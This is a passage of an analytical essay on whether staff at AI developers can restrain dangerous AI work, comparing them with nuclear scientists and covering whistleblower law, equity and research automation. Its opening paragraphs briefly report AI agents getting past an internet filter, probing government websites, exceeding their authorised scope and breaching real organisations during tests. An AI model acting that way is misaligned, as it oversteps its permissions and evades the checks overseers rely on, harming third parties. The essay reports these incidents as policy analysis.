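Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause training, and that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In August the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, training in which models earn rewards for passing tests. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

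Another pause, in September, covered most training and testing in which OpenAI's most capable models used tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had got past an internet filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Zvi's *AI #195* noted that the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

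Anthropic's decisions look similar. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. It then halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had also decided not to release a powerful internal model, "Model 2", but was not slowing development broadly. In its risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

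Staff still influenced these decisions through their ordinary work. They run the tests and investigate the incidents, and executives can act only on what staff find. Reporting those findings is technical advice, which differs from objecting to a decision. No public record shows an executive citing a staff objection, or work stopping because staff refused to do it.

Such evidence could exist without outsiders seeing it. In late November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported serious alarm inside Anthropic and OpenAI about unreleased models. Some employees wanted training to stop, while others thought the problems could be fixed, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety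 requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us". These statements show that both companies wanted to seem responsive, but not that staff had changed a decision.

Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that criticism has an impressive record, partly because companies fear that their staff will conclude they are "the bad guys" and leave. Google's retreat from Maven fits this argument well. It is reasonable to guess that companies also had this fear in 2026, when skilled researchers were scarce and rivals would readily hire them. But such pressure leaves little evidence, because a careful executive would act before anyone resigned.

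### What the law protects

The United States has no general federal law written for AI whistleblowers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it had not become law by the New York hearing, when KSAT described Congress as inactive on AI. The European Union has applied its general whistleblower directive to breaches of its AI Act since 2 August 2026.

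| Rule | Who is protected | What they may report | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem |
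| Federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses, or failure to respond to a serious danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company |
| EU directive and AI Act | Workers, contractors, former staff, applicants and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, national authorities or EU bodies, and in some cases the public |

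SB 53 makes it easier for employees to win retaliation cases. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a reprisal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it.

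The Californian protection is narrow, however. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon may not qualify, because his job was to build models, not manage their risks. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, city councillors or outside evaluators such as METR, so it would not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR. California's older labour law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but a company can take an enormous risk without breaking a law.

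Grassley's bill would fill several of these gaps. It would cover contractors, protect people who report to Congress or report dangers that are not illegal, and stop companies from using contracts to make employees give up their rights. It would not protect someone who went straight to the press.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects workers who go public if reports through official channels bring no adequate response in time, or if they have reason to believe the danger to the public is imminent. It also protects colleagues who help them. But it covers only breaches of EU law, and an employee in San Francisco might struggle to use it against an American company.

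Federal legislation could also weaken the state rules. According to Wiblin, Anthropic had been quietly circulating a draft federal bill that would bar states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. That would override much of the Californian act. He does not say what the bill would do to the whistleblower provisions, but employees would have little scope to report breaches of state requirements that it had removed.

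### What researchers tell surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) is the best-known survey of AI researchers. It reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences, collected in late 2023, before the current models existed. Between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. The median answer was 5 percent in most versions. About 70 percent wanted safety research to get more priority. Roughly 15 percent of those invited replied, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

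The evidence on refusing work is older still and mostly concerns the military. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). About 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to work on military logistics. *'Cool Projects' or 'Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?'* (Aiken, Kagan and Page 2020) surveyed 160 professionals at American companies and found most of them positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded work.

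These results suggest that objections depend heavily on the particular task, which fits the history of Maven. They are much weaker evidence about objections to advanced AI in general, because someone can see a real chance of extinction and still think it better to take part. None of the three surveys measured what a representative sample of staff at today's AI developers would refuse to build. The July letter doesn't show this either, because its signers were self-selected and it didn't commit them to refusing anything.

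### How pay and equity affect dissent

AI developers pay much of their staff's compensation in shares, which gives employees a financial interest in growth. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, employees were expecting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Many would probably have supported him anyway, but they also had a financial reason to do so. The July letter called for companies to slow down together, which shareholders could more easily accept because no company would lose ground to a rival. An employee who persuades only their own company to slow down may reduce the value of their own shares.

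Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested (become his to keep). He told Mills that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation as a result. That supports his sincerity, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He pledged in November to donate his equity. Kokotajlo's willingness to give up his shares in 2024 is similar evidence. But most employees would find such a sacrifice much harder, and those who stay quiet to protect their shares are unlikely to say so.

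Wealth can also make dissent easier. Employees who can sell their vested shares no longer need the salary, and several of the earlier researchers who resigned over safety had presumably worked long enough to reach that point. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 will put more of its staff in that position once they can sell.

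## How far the nuclear record applies to AI researchers

Employees who can afford to object still need their objections to have an effect. The nuclear cases suggest that this is more likely under five conditions:

1. The employer cannot easily replace the objectors.
2. The work still needs people, which was never in doubt for a bomb project.
3. The dangerous work is distinct enough for someone to refuse it and keep doing the rest.
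4. Somebody outside the organisation is able and willing to act on what insiders reveal.
5. Rivals do not simply do the work instead.

### What writers on AI take from the nuclear scientists

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. Most concern treaties, inspection, national strategy or safety rules rather than dissent. The closest to dissent are studies of the scientists who tried to control the bomb in its first years, especially Leo Szilard.

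The physicist Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later urged other physicists to keep fission research secret. In 1939 he lobbied the US government to start a bomb program. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed his petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan. Katja Grace studied these efforts for lessons about advanced AI (Bensinger, 2015, *New report*). According to Hatz, Grace found that they had limited or ambiguous success at best. The secrecy campaign probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their research could be used for.

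*The Scientists, the Statesmen and the Bomb* is more pessimistic. The petition may well never have reached Truman, and Szilard's prominence among the project's scientists did not give him real standing in government. The paper concludes that leading researchers' opinions do not, by themselves, determine how a technology is used. Szilard did get the program he had asked for, though Roosevelt took two years to approve it. Like the leaders of India's atomic agency, he was therefore more successful as an Advocate than as a Brake.

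Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) are more hopeful. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, they studied postwar attempts to put atomic energy under international control and concluded that technical experts have significant power to shape policy if they are politically savvy. Oppenheimer largely drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946. But Truman's administration let Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, reshape the plan, and the scientists were caught unprepared because they were outside the president's inner circle. The diplomat George Kennan called them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Researchers at AI developers may have better access, since some chief executives, such as Dario Amodei, were researchers themselves. But an executive who understands the technology may also be more confident about overruling researchers.

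Other writers reject the nuclear analogy or think it has narrow uses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and lacks an input that governments can control as they control plutonium. It also argues that AI gains strategic value gradually, whereas a first bomb changes a country's position at once. Even the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), which Manhattan Project scientists founded, granted only that the analogy offers some lessons. Hatz replies that the differences can make a comparison useful by showing which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The critics mostly attack proposals for an AI version of the IAEA, but their points about AI's many uses and gradual value are also relevant to what dissent can achieve.

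### Who could replace an objector

The main reason for thinking that AI researchers have power over their employers is that their skills are scarce. Brookings' *Researchers United*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, calls these researchers "society's first line of defense and its last". An accomplished technologist had told its author that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number is hearsay, and the commentary says it has since grown. Pay is better evidence of scarcity, because companies probably wouldn't offer standout researchers $5 million or more a year if they could easily find others.

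However, high pay shows only that some people are hard to replace, and those people may not be the ones who object. OpenAI's staff were able to bring Sam Altman back in 2023 because almost all of them threatened to leave. Most resignations since then have involved one person or a handful. The Brookings commentary concedes that others replace those who resign, "often with similar ideas", and that executives control the budgets for training models.

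AI researchers can also leave and start their own companies, which nuclear scientists could not do. Oppenheimer could not have set up a second Los Alamos, but people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic and later Safe Superintelligence. Brookings counts this as influence, because a new company can show that a different approach works and so put pressure on the old one. But a new company is also another competitor. Anthropic now trains some of the most capable models, and in 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from it with much the same complaint that he made about OpenAI.

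There is little evidence that departures over safety have slowed a company down. OpenAI had lost several safety-minded employees by May 2024 and later released much more capable models. Many of those who left had worked on safety or governance, so the company mostly lost people who would have questioned its plans rather than people it needed to carry them out. Coxon had worked on building models, but the visible effect of his resignation was on the public. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the resignation helped drive a surge of anxiety about AI's existential risks.

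*Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* criticises AI firms for spending so much on star researchers, and argues that well-designed institutions stay productive long after any single contributor has gone. If a company built itself that way, its best-known researchers would find it harder to slow the work by resigning.

### What automation does to staff leverage

AI developers are also starting to replace some of their researchers' work with AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives figures for the company's work, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports a September update.

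| What Anthropic measured | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
| Success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% in late 2025 | 76% in May 2026 |

"Leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

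These are the company's own figures, and outsiders have little to check them against. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The amount of code is also a poor measure of its value. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

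People still direct AI research. In an experiment, Anthropic gave its agents a problem in AI safety: how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

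Another test compared Claude's judgement with Anthropic researchers' judgement. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong choice, and a second copy of Claude judged the best model's proposed next step to be better than the researcher's 64 percent of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. This suggests Claude is useful for catching mistakes but cannot yet replace a good researcher's judgement.

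For now, an employee's leverage depends on which task they refuse to do. Refusing to write code would cause Anthropic little disruption. Refusing to choose experiments or review results would cause more, especially since human code review has become a bottleneck. That bottleneck gives reviewers unusual power to slow work down, but it also gives the company a strong reason to automate review. An automated reviewer already reads every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

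Automation could also leave fewer people with anything to disclose. Chang Hsien-yi knew about Taiwan's nuclear weapons program because he led part of it. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Each week, the company's software flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. An employee could work close to a dangerous project without seeing the record that would reveal it.

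The effect on relations between colleagues is harder to measure. One Anthropic employee said that people used to ask each other for small favours, which created "a little mutual awareness", but now ask Claude instead. This is one person's impression, but it may matter because petitions and joint threats to resign depend on people knowing and trusting each other.

Staff may keep much of their leverage until automation is nearly complete. Fourie's *AI and the Research Team* models a laboratory in which AI takes over tasks from staff but also makes each project cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more projects. In the model, a team whose work AI could eventually do in full typically keeps growing until AI can do nearly all of it, and then shrinks. If AI developers follow this pattern, a growing staff would be poor evidence that employees will keep their influence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*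 (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes better indicators, such as how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of labour.

The decline could come soon. Lermen (2026) cites forecasts by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki predicted a fully automated research system by 2028, and Clark put the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. Lermen warns that both men work for companies that benefit from such expectations.

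Even full automation would leave researchers some influence. Executives would have trouble checking the work of AI agents, as rulers in Hymans's account had trouble checking the work of their scientists. Anthropic expects its staff to move towards oversight and verification. Staff in those jobs could refuse to approve a model, but this would stop a release only if the company or the law required their approval.

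### Looking for a line to refuse to cross

The Göttingen physicists could refuse to work on bombs and continue with reactors, although civilian and military work were never completely separate. In 1946 Oppenheimer hoped to separate them more clearly by "denaturing" reactor fuel, adding an isotope that would make it useless as an explosive but still usable for power. An international authority would then have controlled the military work while governments kept the civilian work. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the idea turned out to be misguided. Sweden's protection research and India's peaceful explosion made the two even harder to distinguish. Still, every bomb needed fissile material, so at least some staff handled something with an obvious military use.

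Most AI research has no equivalent, because the same training improves useful and dangerous abilities together. In the first weeks of an Anthropic project to secure important software, its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. The software's owners could repair these, but an attacker with the same model could use them to break in. An engineer who helped train the model could not have contributed only to the repairs.

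Employees can still oppose particular uses of their work, as Google's staff did with Project Maven. This works best for people who object to weapons or surveillance. It doesn't help someone who thinks humans may lose control of the model itself, since that danger could arise before a company sells the model.

AI researchers could instead refuse to remove people from AI research. The scale that Anthropic uses, which the research group Epoch AI developed, makes this line fairly easy to state. At its highest level, an AI system finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys the solution without human involvement. But the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months through many small changes, each of which probably looked like an improvement to a tool. A researcher who planned to stop at full autonomy might never get a single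 assignment that crossed the line.

Companies or governments could draw clearer lines between permitted and restricted AI work. Hatz describes a 2024 study in which Hickey uses a Cold War missile treaty to argue for making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. A company could, for example, require separate approval before its AI agents changed how it trains their successors, so that its staff would know exactly which step they were refusing.

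Safety work does not fully solve the problem either. Anthropic said such work used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development in one week in July 2026. Much of this work may reduce the danger, but it also makes more powerful models easier to sell and more acceptable to regulators. The agents' experiment on supervising stronger models was a safety project, but it also showed how much research AI could do without people.

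### Who could act on a disclosure

AI developers are private companies, so their employees can appeal to a government that has legal power over their employer. Most nuclear scientists lacked this advantage because states controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, and a scientist who objected was usually objecting to his own government. Chang, for example, had to turn to a foreign government.

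In 2026, the US government had that power but showed little interest in using it. Ghaffary reports that President Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules. California and the European Union were more willing, but their whistleblower laws covered only certain employees or certain breaches. When Chang disclosed details of Taiwan's program, the US government wanted the program to end and could force Taiwan to end it.

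Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to its employees'. This could let them see more than the IAEA's inspectors usually saw. But they would be there at the company's invitation, without the agreements between governments that give inspectors their access. Access alone would not let them stop a training run. In Taiwan, the IAEA's 1976 suspicions led to a shutdown only because the United States acted on them, and evaluators who found something alarming would also need an ally with the power to act.

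They could still make dissent easier. An employee could take a concern to someone already allowed to see the evidence, without going to the press. The three dismissals at OpenAI show that this is safe only if the company has agreed in advance what its staff may tell outsiders.

Insiders may matter more for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, because outsiders can see less. Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. However, the CIA could compare Chang's reports with other intelligence, whereas a regulator who heard a similar claim about an AI developer would have only the company's voluntary releases to check it against. Baker argued in a 2023 study, cited by Hatz, that checking compliance with AI treaties could become manageable if it focuses on chips and governments prepare the methods early. Records of chip use would also help a regulator judge whether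 an employee's claim was right.

### When rivals carry on

When a country gives up the bomb, as Sweden did, one fewer government could start a nuclear war, even if others keep their weapons. But if one AI developer stops, its customers can buy a similar model from a competitor, and the danger that worried the developer may arrive almost as soon.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that a pause by one company would change which company leads, but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. A meaningful pause would need several leading developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic expects it would then slow down or pause too. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep going, because it makes restraint depend on an agreement that does not exist. It is also largely right about the competition,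 especially if the leading companies are only months apart.

Restraint is harder to argue for in AI because the technology's value increases gradually. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, while AI has no obvious point beyond which improvements add little. In 1949 the American advisers could tell Truman that the country's atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation without a hydrogen bomb. An AI researcher would struggle to make a similar case to an executive for settling for last year's model, because customers compare it with this year's.

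Some concessions that staff might win could backfire. In a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues, summarised by Hatz, spending on safety can increase risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Stafford and colleagues also found closely matched competitors particularly dangerous. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied the Manhattan Project's secrecy, argues that rival teams would probably stay close behind even a developer as secretive as Los Alamos. A company that hoped to use its lead for safety work would then have little time to do it.

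Brookings suggests that employees work across companies to agree on common approaches. If researchers at every leading developer refused the same task, no company could replace an objector by hiring from a rival, and none would fall behind the others by giving in. In September 2026, the companies' executives were far from such agreement. Amodei wanted government regulation and a broader slowdown. Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, thought companies would pace themselves safely, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta preferred to rely on independent evaluators.

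National borders are a bigger obstacle. RAND researchers whom Hatz cites conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The researchers expect rivals to distrust any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. A norm that began among American employees could meet the same suspicion in China, even if those employees were sincere. Four American companies employed 98 percent of those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day, so the letter offered little evidence that researchers elsewhere would also hold back.
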